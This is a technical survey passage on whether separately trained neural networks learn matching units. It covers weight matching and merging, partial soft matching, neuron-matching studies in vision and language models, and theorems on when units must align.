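Copies trained from different seeds did much better than the pixel network. But the gap between them and a network stitched to itself was larger than under ordinary stitching, so the new method finds differences that ordinary stitching misses. How much these differences matter is unclear, because the artificial inputs need not look like photographs. Two copies could give matching responses to every photograph and still respond differently to altered noise. Copies trained to resist adversarial examples (images with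 small changes designed to cause mistakes) were consistently more similar to each other than ordinary copies were.

### Averaging the weights after reordering the units

Merging two networks is a stricter test than stitching them because it allows only a reordering of units and adds no trained layer that could learn the task. To merge networks A and B, one reorders B's units to match A's, averages the two sets of weights, and measures how much the loss rises. Without the reordering, the averaged network usually performs very poorly, since averaging might combine the weights of a unit that detects dogs with those of a unit that detects wheels.

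Ainsworth, Hayase and Srinivasa (2022), in *Git Re-Basin*, proposed several ways to find the reordering. One of them needs no images. It chooses a permutation $P_\ell$ for each layer to maximise the agreement between the weights,

$$\sum_\ell \big\langle W^A_\ell,\; P_\ell\, W^B_\ell\, P_{\ell-1}^\top \big\rangle,$$

where the brackets stand for the sum of the products of corresponding weights. The layers depend on one another, because reordering one layer's units also reorders the next layer's inputs. Finding the best solution is too hard in general, so the algorithm improves one layer at a time until nothing changes. With $\theta_A$ for A's weights and $\pi(\theta_B)$ for B's reordered weights, the rise in loss at the midpoint, called the *barrier*, is

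$$L\!\left(\tfrac12\theta_A + \tfrac12\pi(\theta_B)\right) - \tfrac12\big[L(\theta_A) + L(\theta_B)\big].$$

For ResNet-20 networks trained on CIFAR-10, the barrier disappeared only when the networks were much wider than usual. The pair with no barrier had 32 times the normal number of channels. At normal width, a clear barrier remained.

#### Why averaging weakens the signal

Jordan, Sedghi and colleagues (2022), in *REPAIR*, found that part of the remaining barrier had a simple cause. If two matched units have variance 1 and correlation $\rho$ before ReLU, their average has a variance of only

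$$\frac{1+\rho}{2}.$$

With $\rho = 0.34$, conv4's average correlation in 2015, the variance falls to 0.67. This is only an illustration, because that correlation was measured after ReLU. The next layer receives inputs that vary less and reduces their variation further, so little may remain at the end of a deep network. REPAIR rescales each merged unit so that its mean and standard deviation equal the averages of those in the two original networks. Adding this step to the matching cut the barrier by 90% for ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 and by 74% for ResNet-50 on ImageNet.

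The same arithmetic shows that a barrier near zero doesn't mean every unit has a close partner. The merged unit's correlation with each of the original units is $\sqrt{(1+\rho)/2}$, which is 0.82 for $\rho = 0.34$ and still 0.71 for two uncorrelated units. Rescaling doesn't change these correlations. A merged network can therefore keep a good deal of both originals even if their units match poorly.

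Ito, Yamada and Kumagai (2024) reached a similar conclusion from the weights, in *Analysis of Linear Mode Connectivity via Permutation-Based Weight Matching*. Reordering the units brought the two networks' weights only slightly closer overall, but it aligned the directions in which each layer's weights act most strongly. Merging can succeed when these dominant directions agree, even if the weaker ones, which might carry rare features, do not.

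#### The effect of width

Csiszárik and colleagues found that the accuracy of stitched ResNet-20 networks also rose with width, although it was already high at normal width. A wider layer has more candidate matches for each unit and less need to store several features in one unit. Either could make a one-to-one match easier to find, but these experiments don't separate the two effects.

Very wide networks trained separately can match closely enough, up to the order of their units, for averaging to work. This is limited evidence about the AlexNet copies of 2015, which had 384 channels in conv4, because networks of ordinary width may not match as well. A high barrier also doesn't prove that two networks learned different representations. The search may have missed a better reordering, or the networks may share features in a rotated form that no reordering can align.

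Merging also involves every layer at once, so the barrier can't be traced to a particular one. To test conv4 alone, one can stitch the two networks there with a layer that can only reorder and rescale units, which Bansal and colleagues' definition of stitching permits. One can then compare the resulting accuracy with that of a rotation and of a full linear mapping, both fitted by direct matching. The differences show how much accuracy B's upper half loses when each of its inputs has to come from a single unit of A.

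## Finding features that only one network has

A failed mapping does not by itself show that network B lacks a feature, since a better mapping may exist. Researchers can make a more convincing argument by taking a unit in network A that the best mapping from B leaves mostly unexplained, such as one in conv4, and checking the ordinary reasons for the failure. The fit may still be noisy. B may compute the same feature in conv3 or conv5. Or perhaps only some copies of the network learn the feature, and B is one that didn't. If none of these is true, the feature is particular to A's seed.

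Noise is the easiest explanation to check. A trained network normally gives the same response to the same image, so the noise comes from fitting the mapping to too few images. One can add images until the score stops rising.

It also helps to compare the unit's responses before and after adding pixel noise to every image, at a level too faint for a person to notice. If the two sets of responses from A's unit have a correlation of only 0.6, much of what the unit does depends on details that no other network is likely to reproduce, and it would be hard to justify calling that part a feature.

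### Letting units stay unmatched

One-to-one matching gives every unit a partner, even a unit that has no counterpart. These forced pairs can also break up good ones. Take two units in each network, with these correlations:

| | $b_1$ | $b_2$ |
|---|---|---|
| $a_1$ | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| $a_2$ | 0.7 | 0.1 |

The highest total, 1.5, comes from matching $a_1$ with $b_2$ and $a_2$ with $b_1$. This matching excludes the best pair, $a_1$ and $b_1$, because pairing them would leave $a_2$ with an almost unrelated partner.

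Kapoor, Williams and Khosla (2026), in *Partial Soft-Matching Distance for Neural Representational Comparison with Partial Unit Correspondence*, remove the obligation to match everything. Their method works like soft matching, except that only a fraction $f$ of the total weight has to find a partner:

$$\max_{P}\sum_{i,j}P_{ij}\,c_{ij}, \qquad P_{ij}\ge 0,\quad \sum_j P_{ij}\le \frac{1}{N_A},\quad \sum_i P_{ij}\le \frac{1}{N_B},\quad \sum_{i,j}P_{ij}=f.$$

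For two layers of equal width $N$, this means choosing the $fN$ pairs whose correlations have the largest sum. In the example, setting $f = 0.5$ pairs $a_1$ with $b_1$ and leaves out the other two units.

But $a_2$ has a correlation of 0.7 with $b_1$. It is unmatched because $b_1$ is already matched to $a_1$, just as the sixth face unit is left unmatched when the other network has only five. An unmatched unit therefore may, but need not, represent a feature that B lacks, and the next step is to try predicting it from all of B's units together.

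#### Choosing how many units to leave out

The result depends on $f$, which nobody knows in advance. Kapoor, Williams and Khosla try a range of values, plot the total cost of the matching against the share left out, and choose the point where the curve bends most. If $\zeta_i$ is the cost at the $i$-th value, the bend there is

$$\lvert \zeta_{i+1} - 2\zeta_i + \zeta_{i-1} \rvert.$$

When the layers have equal width, each step usually adds one more pair of units, and the curve bends most where the next pair is much less correlated than the last. If six pairs have a correlation of 0.9 and four have 0.3, the curve bends after the sixth pair. In one simulation, the two layers shared 100 units, and one layer had 20 additional noise units while the other had 90. The method left out 47% of the weight, which matches the share of noise units in the larger layer.

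If the correlations instead fall steadily from 0.9 to 0, every bend is the same size and the choice of $f$ is arbitrary. Kapoor, Williams and Khosla warn that the method often picks a value near one end of the range when the curve is smooth. This may have happened in their own brain data, where the method kept 98% or 99% of the voxels (small volumes of brain tissue) in nine of 15 comparisons. A steady decline also seems plausible for a trained layer, since features can partly recur in the other network. They suggest inspecting the curve or reporting the area under it, and reporting the whole curve is safer than reporting a single unmatched share.

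#### Results for two copies of ResNet-18

Kapoor, Williams and Khosla compared two ResNet-18 networks trained on ImageNet from different seeds. They ranked the channels in an early, a middle and a late layer by how well they matched, and excluded the worst from the comparison without removing them from the network. The remaining channels aligned almost as well as those chosen by a brute-force search, which removes each unit in turn and repeats the matching each time.

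A simpler method, which computes one full matching and keeps the units with the highest correlations, did much worse in their test. This is odd because, for layers of equal width, the full matching is a list of pairs, and dropping the worst pairs can't lower the average correlation. The published pseudocode sorts the units by correlation and keeps the first ones, which would be the worst if the sort is ascending. The simpler method may be worth testing again on copies of the same network.

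The researchers also generated the image that most strongly activates each channel. The two images looked nearly identical for pairs in the best-matched 10% and clearly different for pairs in the worst-matched 10%. The first result is good evidence that some channels recur across networks. The second is weaker evidence of different computations, because the worst-matched pairs are by definition those whose units respond most differently. B could still have the content of A's channel spread over ten of its own channels, none of which would produce a similar image.

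### Looking for the feature at another depth

Comparing conv4 in A only with conv4 in B makes a feature look missing if B computes it one layer earlier or later. The usual remedy is to compare each layer of A with every layer of B and keep the best match, but then several layers of A may match the same layer of B, leaving other layers of B unmatched.

Shah and Khosla (2025), in *Representational Alignment Across Model Layers and Brain Regions with Multi-Level Optimal Transport*, match all the layers at once. They first compute the soft matching cost $C_{\ell m}$ between every layer $\ell$ of one network and every layer $m$ of the other. Then they treat whole layers the way soft matching treats units, and look for the weights $Q_{\ell m}$ that minimise

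$$\sum_{\ell,m} Q_{\ell m}\, C_{\ell m}, \qquad Q_{\ell m}\ge 0,\quad \sum_m Q_{\ell m}=\frac{1}{L_A},\quad \sum_\ell Q_{\ell m}=\frac{1}{L_B},$$

where $L_A$ and $L_B$ are the numbers of layers. If A has two layers and B has three, each layer of A has a weight of 1/2 to give and each layer of B has room for 1/3, so at least one layer of A has to split its weight.

The method matched layers of language models in a sensible order, pairing early layers with early ones and spreading a layer of a shallow model over several neighbouring layers of a deeper one. The gain in score was modest. Between two Llama models with 1 billion and 3 billion parameters, the reconstructed activations had an average correlation of 0.558 with the real ones, compared with 0.505 from pairing each layer with its own best match. Shuffling the layer assignment at random still gave 0.510, so most of the score didn't depend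 on finding the right layers.

For vision transformers, the method beat matching each layer independently in only five of ten comparisons. It did better in all ten when both methods could also rotate the activations, but the rotated baseline looks faulty. On Shah and Khosla's measure of how closely a layer matching follows the order of depth, this baseline scored exactly 0.50 every time, as it would if every layer were matched to the same first or last layer. The cause may be a lack of scaling, as in Balogh and Jelasity's Procrustes test.

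The method has a more basic limit when it compares two copies of the same network. Shah and Khosla prove that when two networks have the same number of layers, the best solution pairs each layer of one with exactly one layer of the other. The method could therefore detect that two whole layers had changed places, but it can't show that B has half of A's conv4 features in conv3 and the other half in conv5.

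Finding features that only one network has requires a search unit by unit. Suppose conv4 in network B explains 30% of the variance of a unit in network A, and B's conv4 and conv5 together explain 60%. B may well compute the feature one layer later. But extra predictors alone would improve the score somewhat, so the baseline adds an untrained layer that receives the same conv4 output. If the untrained layer raises the score only to 35%, most of the gain from conv5 comes from something B learned.

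### Why two networks are not enough

Suppose the feature appears at no depth in B. It could be one that half of all copies learn, or one that A alone will ever learn, and a single comparison can't tell these apart. If each copy learns the feature with probability $p$, independently of the others, then the chance that $K$ further copies all lack it is

$$(1-p)^K.$$

If one copy in ten learns a feature, the chance that every further copy lacks it is 90% with one further copy, 35% with ten and about 4% with 30. So if 30 further copies all lack the feature, one can be fairly confident that fewer than one copy in ten learns it, but no number of copies can prove that it is unique.

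A whole layer is more informative, because the share of its features left unmatched should fall as one adds copies. That share approaches zero if every feature comes from a common pool, since each one eventually turns up, but levels off above zero if some features occur only in A. Two invented layers show how these cases can look the same in a single comparison. In both, 60% of A's features each occur in 90% of copies. In the first layer, the other 40% each occur in 15% of copies. In the second, another 30% each occur in 20% of copies, and the remaining 10% occur only in A.

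| Further copies | Unmatched share, common pool | Unmatched share, 10% found only in A |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 40% |
| 5 | 18% | 20% |
| 10 | 8% | 13% |
| 20 | 2% | 10% |

Even ten copies separate these two cases only moderately well, and adding copies makes false matches more likely. With 20 copies of a 384-unit layer, each unit has 7,680 candidate matches. If the variance is spread over the equivalent of 100 equal directions, the best correlation expected by chance rises from about 0.3 with one copy to nearly 0.4 with 20. The shuffled baseline therefore has to repeat the search over all the copies.

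In Paulo and Belrose's comparison of sparse autoencoders, the share of features without a match fell from about 58% with one other autoencoder to about 35% with eight. All the autoencoders described the same activations, so even the remaining 35% can't be features that only one network has.

#### What large searches have found

In *Rosetta Neurons*, Dravid, Gandelsman and colleagues (2023) searched for units that recur across five recognition models and three image generators. Three of the recognition models were ResNet-50 networks trained in different ways. For each pair of models, the researchers compared every unit in one with the units in all layers of the other, so matching units could be at different depths. They matched two units only if each was among the other's five most correlated units. After merging duplicates, they typically found around 50 shared concepts, such as object parts,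 contours and colours.

This is strong evidence for a common core, since the models differ in far more than their seeds. But it reveals little about features outside the core, because the list includes only concepts that appeared in every recognition model compared, and adding models can only shorten it. Finding unique features requires identifying the units that match in none of the other networks. Some matches may also be spurious, as the paper acknowledges. For example, in one picture of a dog with no visible tongue, two matched units responded where the tongue would normally be.

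Dravid, Bahri and colleagues (2026), in *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale*, applied a stricter version of the search to transformers, keeping only pairs in which each neuron was the other's single best match. One of their tests compared language models of the Pythia family that differed only in their seeds:

| Model size (parameters) | Neurons | Matched neurons | Share matched |
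|---|---|---|---|
| 14 million | 3,072 | 517 | 17% |
| 31 million | 6,144 | 778 | 13% |
| 70 million | 12,288 | 1,535 | 12% |
| 160 million | 36,864 | 3,156 | 9% |
| 410 million | 98,304 | 5,178 | 5% |

Doubling the number of neurons produced only about 1.6 times as many matches. The match counts barely changed after the first sixth of training, so longer training would probably not have closed the gap.

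It would be a mistake to conclude that 95% of the largest model is unique to its seed. Dravid and colleagues explain the pattern by superposition. A network gives its most important features neurons of their own and mixes the rest, and each copy mixes them differently. Suppose two neurons share one feature, and everything else in them is unrelated. If $s_A$ and $s_B$ are the variance from the shared feature divided by the variance from everything else, the correlation between the neurons is

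$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{(1+1/s_A)(1+1/s_B)}}.$$

When the feature accounts for half the variance of each neuron, this comes to 0.5, the threshold that Li and colleagues used in 2015.

An unmatched neuron that detects a feature the other network lacks should respond to one recognisable thing, while one that mixes shared features should respond to several unrelated things. For vision models of the OpenCLIP family, the researchers asked a language model whether the 20 images that excited a neuron most had a single visual feature in common. In larger models, this was true of more of the matched neurons and fewer of the unmatched ones. This suggests that most unmatched neurons mix features, but a minority may respond to only one. Those are the ones to examine first in a search for unique features.

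Applying the stricter rule to a single convolutional layer requires an estimate of how many matches would occur by chance. If the correlations between two unrelated 384-unit layers were independent, about 192 units would have a mutual best match by chance. In the transformers, shuffling the inputs left only about 20 to 100 matches in the whole network, but a small layer may behave differently.

#### Networks whose true units are known

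Nobody knows which features a network trained on photographs ought to learn. Teacher-student experiments avoid this problem by training networks (the students) to reproduce the output of a small network (the teacher) whose units are known. In *Expand-and-Cluster*, Martinelli and colleagues (2023) trained ten students with eight times as many units per hidden layer as the teacher, then grouped the students' units, kept those that recurred and pruned the rest. For teachers with two and three hidden layers, this method recovered the teacher's units plus one or two superfluous ones. Ten students with the same width as the teacher failed to recover it, and even the best of them had a loss at least eight orders of magnitude higher.

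So separate training runs can learn the same units when a single right answer exists and the students are wide enough to find it. The failure at the correct width suggests that features may also appear unique because a narrow network got stuck with a poor solution. Even in this favourable setting, the method kept a few units that the teacher didn't have. One teacher had only four units in its first hidden layer and two in its second, and nobody knows whether ImageNet has a single best set of features.

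### Evidence that deep layers differ

Some of the better evidence for real differences comes from measures that ignore how features are arranged across units. In *Individual differences among deep neural network models*, Mehrer, Spoerer and colleagues (2020) trained copies of a network that differed only in their starting weights, then compared the distances between images in one copy with the distances between the same images in another. Rotating a layer does not change these distances, yet the similarity between copies still fell with depth. The copies differed mostly in how they arranged individual images within a category, while the category centres matched better.

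This rules out rotation as the whole explanation, but not stretching, ReLU or superposition. The result shows that the geometry differs between copies, but that doesn't establish that one copy has features the other lacks.

Deep layers differ even more on unfamiliar images. Kapoor and colleagues measured this with the Procrustes score on 17 sets of altered images, such as photographs redrawn in the style of a painting. In the deep layers, the copies matched better on the sets they classified more accurately. Networks trained without labels showed the same pattern with depth.

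Units in two networks may respond similarly to familiar images partly because the features they detect occur together there. For example, if fur and floppy ears nearly always appear in the same photographs, a unit that detects fur in one network will seem to match a unit that detects floppy ears in the other. A picture with floppy ears but no fur separates them, so unfamiliar images can show that units which seem to match on ordinary photographs detect different features.

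The score could fall even if both copies have the same features. In a deep layer, much of the geometry reflects which class the network assigns to each image, so two copies that make different mistakes will have different geometries. Deep layers also have more channels (512 at the end of ResNet-18, compared with 64 at the start), so a small set of images lowers their held-out scores more. A fair comparison needs equal numbers of familiar and unfamiliar images, and ideally a score for only the images that both copies classify correctly.

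More training seems unlikely to remove the differences. Kapoor and colleagues tracked the Procrustes score during training and found that nearly all of the eventual alignment appeared within the first pass through the images, while accuracy kept improving long afterwards.

### Whether unmatched units matter

A feature that only A has may still have no effect on A's output. To test this directly, Li and colleagues proposed in 2015 switching off the unmatched units and measuring how much the output suffers. Dravid and colleagues did this with a Pythia model of 160 million parameters. They set to zero 2,672 neurons that had a match in another language model, GPT-2, and in a separate run zeroed the same number of unmatched neurons from the same layers. They repeated the second run with five different samples. Removing the matched neurons damaged the model's predictions far more.

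An unmatched neuron therefore mattered less, on average, than a matched one. But the model had about 34,000 unmatched neurons, and each sample removed only about 8% of them. If several neurons carry the same content, removing a few may do little harm even when the group as a whole is essential. Removing increasing shares of both populations would better show what each contributes.

Convolutional networks may behave differently from a language model. The bird classifiers of Liang and colleagues lost no accuracy without their unshared content, but the layers above were retrained and could have compensated for the loss. Switching off units while keeping the weights fixed shows which units a network relies on.

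The method of switching a unit off also matters. Zero is the normal value for a channel that is rarely active. For a channel that is active on most images, zero may be an unusual input to the next layer, and holding the channel at its average is less disruptive. The controls should be units from the same layer with similar activity and outgoing weights, since otherwise the test may only show that stronger units matter more.

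Overall accuracy is a poor measure for rare features. If a unit is active on one image in 1,000, setting it to zero can change accuracy by at most 0.1 percentage points. A better measure is how much A's accuracy drops on the images that activate the unit. B should be tested on the same images. If A's accuracy drops and B makes more mistakes than the intact A, B probably lacks something useful. If B does just as well, it has another way of recognising the images, which could be a different feature or the same one in a form that the mapping missed.

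## What theory says about when units must match

Whether an unmatched unit in conv4 is surprising depends on how many different hidden layers can solve the task. If many can, two copies of the network will end up with different units. If nearly all solutions use the same units, a poor match is more likely to come from a faulty measurement or incomplete training. Mathematical results from 2025 and 2026 support the view that many different layers can solve the task in networks without an activation function, and that nearly all solutions use the same units in networks with one, provided the task needs most of the layer.

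### Linear networks leave the hidden layer free

Take a network with one hidden layer and no activation function, so that its output is $W_2W_1x$. For any invertible matrix $Q$,

$$(W_2Q^{-1})(QW_1)\,x = W_2W_1\,x.$$

The network on the left has the hidden representation $QW_1x$ instead of $W_1x$, but gives the same output for every input. Since $Q$ can rotate, stretch and shear, each hidden unit can become almost any mixture of the original units without changing the network's output.

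Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025), in *Not all solutions are created equal*, derived every hidden layer that lets such a network solve a given task. There are more of these than $Q$ accounts for, because hidden units can also carry parts of the input that the output doesn't need. In one example, the researchers chose the weights so that the hidden activations, plotted as points, formed the shape of an elephant, and the network still solved its task perfectly.

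This freedom can also make a linear mapping fail. When Braun and colleagues compared networks that computed the same function, linear prediction did worst when the source layer kept only what the task needed and the target layer also carried irrelevant input. A linear mapping from network B to network A can therefore fail because A computes a pattern it doesn't use, while B never computes that pattern.

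Robustness to noise in the weights removes much of the freedom. Suppose a network with a single hidden unit has to compute $4x$. It can use the weights 2 and 2, or 8 and 0.5. An error of 0.1 in one weight changes the output by 0.1 times the other weight, so the first network is off by $0.2x$ whichever weight is wrong, while the second can be off by $0.8x$. For a whole layer, the solutions that suffer least from weight noise are those that minimise

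$$\lVert W_1X\rVert^2 + \lVert W_2\rVert^2,$$

where the columns of $X$ are the inputs. Braun and colleagues prove that all these solutions have the same hidden representation up to a rotation or reflection. Two such networks would get a perfect Procrustes score but could still do badly under one-to-one matching. Robustness to noise in the input does not have this effect, and neither does good performance on new data.

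Training often favours small weights, which might help explain why real networks share so much of their geometry. But the proof only covers which solutions exist, so it doesn't show which ones training finds.

### How ReLU removes most of this freedom

With ReLU, the same trick gives the network $W_2Q^{-1}\max(QW_1x,\,0)$. For this to equal the original network whatever the weights are, $Q$ has to satisfy

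$$\max(Qz,\,0) = Q\max(z,\,0)$$

for every pre-activation vector $z$. Let $z$ be 1 for unit $j$, −1 for unit $k$ and 0 for all others. Row $i$ of the equation then reads

$$\max(q_{ij} - q_{ik},\,0) = q_{ij}.$$

So no entry of $Q$ can be negative, and if $q_{ij}$ is positive, $q_{ik}$ must be zero. Each row therefore has at most one nonzero entry, and since $Q$ is invertible, so does each column. $Q$ can then only reorder the units and multiply each by a positive number, and neither change affects a matching based on correlation.

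A ReLU network has some other freedoms that $Q$ doesn't cover. Braun and colleagues list several changes that leave its output exactly the same:

- adding a unit with arbitrary incoming weights and no outgoing ones;
- duplicating a unit and halving the outgoing weights of both copies;
- changing the first layer's weights along input directions that never occur in the data.

They also trained a ReLU network with 1,024 hidden units on handwritten digits, then altered its hidden activations for 1,024 images until the activations formed a picture of two elephants. The network's predicted labels stayed the same for the whole training set. Keeping the labels the same is a looser requirement than keeping the output the same, but it is closer to what two copies with similar accuracy have in common.

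The derivation also assumes that every combination of pre-activation signs occurs. If a unit's pre-activation is positive for every image, ReLU never changes it, and the unit can mix with others as freely as in a linear network. A theorem about real layers must therefore count only the units whose nonlinearity makes a difference.

### The weak-strong theorem

Yamins and Nayebi prove such a theorem for pre-activations. They call two layers *weakly aligned* if an affine map (a linear map plus a constant) turns one into the other without losing information:

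$$z^B_\ell = T z^A_\ell + a.$$

The layers are *strongly aligned* if the map does no more than pair the units and rescale them, so that each unit $j$ of A has its own partner $\pi(j)$ in B with

$$z^B_{\ell,\pi(j)} = \alpha_j\, z^A_{\ell,j}, \qquad \alpha_j \neq 0.$$

A unit's axis is *used* if its pre-activation is positive for some of the data and negative for others, and the next layer gives its output a nonzero weight. The formal definition also requires that no other counted unit has exactly the same on/off boundary. The number of axes the task requires in layer $\ell$, written $m_\ell(\varepsilon)$, is the smallest number of used axes in that layer with which a network of the given design can reach a loss of $\varepsilon$.

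Suppose two networks are weakly aligned both at layer $\ell$ and at the layer after it. The theorem then states that every used unit in A has an exact partner in B. If A has $d_\ell$ units in the layer and reaches a loss of $\varepsilon$, the share of its units with a partner is at least

$$\mathrm{AxisAlign}_\ell \ge \frac{m_\ell(\varepsilon)}{d_\ell}.$$

#### Why an affine map cannot hide a kink

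The proof uses ReLU's kink at zero, where its slope jumps from 0 to 1. Suppose network A has two units with pre-activations $z_1$ and $z_2$, and network B has the same two rotated by 45 degrees, $(z_1+z_2)/\sqrt2$ and $(z_1-z_2)/\sqrt2$. These two layers are weakly aligned. As functions of $z_1$ and $z_2$, A's inputs to the next layer have kinks along the lines $z_1 = 0$ and $z_2 = 0$, while B's have kinks along the diagonals $z_1 = \pm z_2$. An affine map of A's values can't create a kink on a diagonal where A has none, so the next layers cannot be weakly aligned.

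In general, when the data cross the line $z_j = 0$, the slope of the next layer's inputs jumps in proportion to unit $j$'s outgoing weights. A map that loses no information can't remove this jump, so B must have a kink in the same place. Two affine functions that are zero in the same places are multiples of each other, so B's unit is a rescaled copy of A's. Softplus has no kink, so the proof uses its curvature instead, and the matching units must be equal without rescaling.

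Kapoor and colleagues may have found no shared axes in vision transformers because they compared vectors from the residual stream, the running sum to which each layer adds its result. Yamins and Nayebi show that their theorem doesn't fix the axes of that sum. It does apply to the hidden units inside each layer, where a nonlinearity acts on one unit at a time.

#### A layer with 384 units

If a task requires 300 axes in a layer of 384 units, at least 300 of A's units (78%) have an exact partner in B. Even if the other 84 correlated with nothing in B, the average correlation between partners across all 384 units would be 0.78.

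The conv4 layers of Li and colleagues also had 384 units, but only about 8% of them had a partner with a correlation above 0.5. Either the task requires no more than about 30 axes there, or conv4 and conv5 were not exactly weakly aligned. The second seems much more likely. (A third possibility is that some partners were displaced. In a convolutional layer, the theorem counts each channel at each position as a separate axis, so it permits a partner at a neighbouring position, which their correlations would have missed.)

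Real layers never align exactly, so Yamins and Nayebi also prove an approximate version. It counts the pairs that reach a score of at least $\theta$, where a score of 1 means a perfect match. For units with a mean of zero and a correlation of $r$, the score works out as $1-\sqrt{(1-r)/2}$. A threshold of $\theta = 0.5$ therefore corresponds to a correlation of 0.5, and $\theta = 0.78$ to about 0.9. The bound becomes

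$$\mathrm{AxisAlign}^{\theta}_\ell \ge \frac{m_\ell(\varepsilon)}{d_\ell} - \frac{\big(\lVert W^B_{\ell+1}\rVert\,\omega_\ell + \omega_{\ell+1}\big)^2}{\kappa(\theta)^2\, d_\ell},$$

where $\omega_\ell$ and $\omega_{\ell+1}$ are the root-mean-square errors of the affine maps at the two layers. If the expression in brackets is 10 times $\kappa$, up to 100 units can fall below the threshold, and the guarantee drops from 78% to (300 − 100)/384, or 52%. At about 17 times $\kappa$, nothing is left of it. The proof establishes only that $\kappa$ is greater than zero. It gives no value for it, so nobody can yet say how good an affine fit has to be before the units must match.

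#### What the measured zippering effect implies

Thobani and colleagues measured a close linear fit that drops after each activation function and recovers at the next layer. Yamins and Nayebi interpret this pattern as a sign that the networks use their nonlinearities.

But if the exact theorem applied to all the units in a layer, there would be no drop, because units that are equal before softplus are also equal after it. The drop therefore suggests that the copies were not close enough to weak alignment for their units to pair up. Soft matching suggests the same, since even corresponding layers looked different under it. Evidently, the units in these networks did not match closely even though an affine map fit well before the activation function.

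### How alignment spreads back from the last layer

The weak-strong theorem doesn't explain why two adjacent layers should be weakly aligned. The *zippering theorem* addresses this by assuming weak alignment only at the last layer compared and deriving a match between units in the layers before it.

Suppose the pre-activations of layer $r+1$ agree in both networks, after an affine map if necessary. Each network builds them from its own units in layer $r$, so

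$$b + \sum_j v_j \max(g_j(x),\,0) = \tilde b + \sum_i \tilde v_i \max(\tilde g_i(x),\,0)$$

for every input $x$, where $g_j$ and $\tilde g_i$ are the units' pre-activations as functions of the image. If each unit produces a kink that no other unit in its layer produces, every kink on the left must also appear on the right. This pairs the units of layer $r$, which then agree up to their order and a positive scale. The same argument applies to layer $r-1$, and so on back through the network.

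#### The conditions

The layers must be *minimal*, meaning that each unit is used and has its own kink, and no group of units cancels out. For example, $\max(t,0) - \max(-t,0) = t$, so two opposite units can combine into a linear function, which has no kink. Pruning unused units and merging duplicates can bring a layer closer to this condition.

ReLU networks need a further condition. A unit deep in the network can have kinks in several separate regions of the input space, and all of them must match kinks of the same unit in the other network. Yamins and Nayebi call this a strong assumption and would like to replace it with something better.

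The parameters also have to be *generic*, which excludes certain coincidences. For instance, some pairs of small softplus networks have identical outputs but different hidden units. In one such case, the architecture has 15 parameters, but the networks with this property form a family with only 12 free parameters, so choosing all 15 at random would produce one with probability zero. Training does not choose parameters at random, so it could favour these exceptions. Yamins and Nayebi see no reason why it should, but they leave the question open.

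The starting assumption, that the two networks align at the last layer, may be the hardest to meet. For a classifier, it means that an affine map turns one network's class scores into the other's for every image, which similar accuracy doesn't guarantee.

#### How the error grows

If the last layer $s$ has a small mismatch $e_s$, some units in an earlier layer $r$ may miss the threshold $\theta$. For ReLU units scaled to a root-mean-square value of 1, Yamins and Nayebi prove that their number is at most

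$$\left(\frac{L_r\,L_{r+1}\cdots L_{s-1}\;e_s}{1-\theta}\right)^2.$$ The constant $L_\ell$ limits how much larger the mismatch at layer $\ell$ can be than at the layer after it. These constants multiply on the way back. Suppose that $e_s = 0.5$, $\theta = 0.5$, every $L_\ell$ is 2 and every layer has 384 units:

| Layers back from the last | Units that may fail | Guaranteed share |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 99% |
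| 2 | 16 | 96% |
| 3 | 64 | 83% |
| 4 | 256 | 33% |
| 5 | 1,024, more than the layer has | none |

The numbers are invented because Yamins and Nayebi have not calculated the constants for any standard architecture. The theorem also applies only while the mismatch at each step stays below an unknown limit. If the constants were close to 1, the guarantee could extend back through many layers.

### Predictions for middle layers and wide networks

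The following predictions are inferences from the two theorems.

If every constant is above 1, the zippering guarantee weakens towards the input. Measured alignment, however, is highest in the early layers and declines with depth. This doesn't contradict the theorem, which gives only a lower limit, but the good match in early layers probably has another cause. The obvious candidate is that both networks receive the same images and have had few layers in which to diverge.

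One might expect units to match worst in the middle layers, because these are far from both the shared input and the shared labels. Matching did dip at conv4 in the 2015 AlexNet copies, but the ResNet and VGG networks of Kapoor and colleagues showed no such dip.

Widening a layer also lowers the guaranteed share of matched units. If the task requires 300 axes and the layer grows from 384 to 768 units, that share falls from 78% to 39%. A very wide middle layer could have hundreds of unmatched units even though both networks solve the task in the same way. The spare units might be duplicates, or they might compute patterns that later layers ignore. In that case, switching off unmatched units should do less damage than switching off matched ones, as Dravid and colleagues found in a language model.

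However, a wide network may use all its units even if a narrower network could do the same task with fewer. The weak-strong theorem covers every used unit, including those the task doesn't require. If most units in a wide layer are used but have no partner, the more likely reason is that the layers were not weakly aligned. The merging experiments also give some reason to doubt that the share of matched units falls with width, because separately trained networks merged better as they became wider. But networks can merge well without close partners, so those experiments don't rule out such a fall.

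#### Measuring how many axes a task requires

Yamins and Nayebi expect the ratio $m_\ell/d_\ell$ to be moderate or high in practice, because larger models keep improving and so seem to use their extra units. They suggest measuring the ratio by pruning units or retraining the network with a narrower layer.

Such experiments can only show that the ratio is low. If AlexNet reaches the same loss with 200 channels in conv4, the task requires at most 200 of the 384. If it doesn't, the task may require more than 200, or training may have missed a solution that exists. In the *Expand-and-Cluster* experiments, students with exactly the right number of units failed to recover the teacher, although a perfect solution existed. Failed training runs therefore can't prove the lower limit on $m_\ell$ that the guarantee requires.

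### Alignment appears early in training

The theorems formalise the *contravariance principle*, which Rosa Cao and Daniel Yamins proposed in 2024. Under this principle, a harder task has fewer solutions, so any two of its solutions will be more alike.

Kapoor and colleagues see the early alignment of their networks as evidence against this explanation. Nearly all of the alignment appeared within the first epoch (one pass through the training images), so they concluded that most of the convergence comes from the shared images, the architecture and the early dynamics of training, and little from the final solution to the task.

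Two copies might align early just because they pass through the same stages at the same time, so the researchers also compared each stage of training with a fully trained network. The score again rose steeply in the first epoch and then levelled off. ResNet-50 networks trained without labels showed the same pattern, so the early rise does not require class labels.

A defender of contravariance could make several replies:

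- The first epoch already includes a lot of learning. ImageNet has more than a million training images, and Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge that they did not determine when within the epoch the alignment appeared. This reply is weaker for CIFAR-100, where an epoch has only 50,000 images and alignment also came early.
- Procrustes alignment measures geometry, while the weak-strong theorem is about units. Two copies could settle on a common geometry in the first epoch and on common units later. Repeating the permutation test at each stage, with and without rotation, would show whether they do.
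- The score may miss small changes that matter for the task, a limitation that Kapoor and colleagues also mention.

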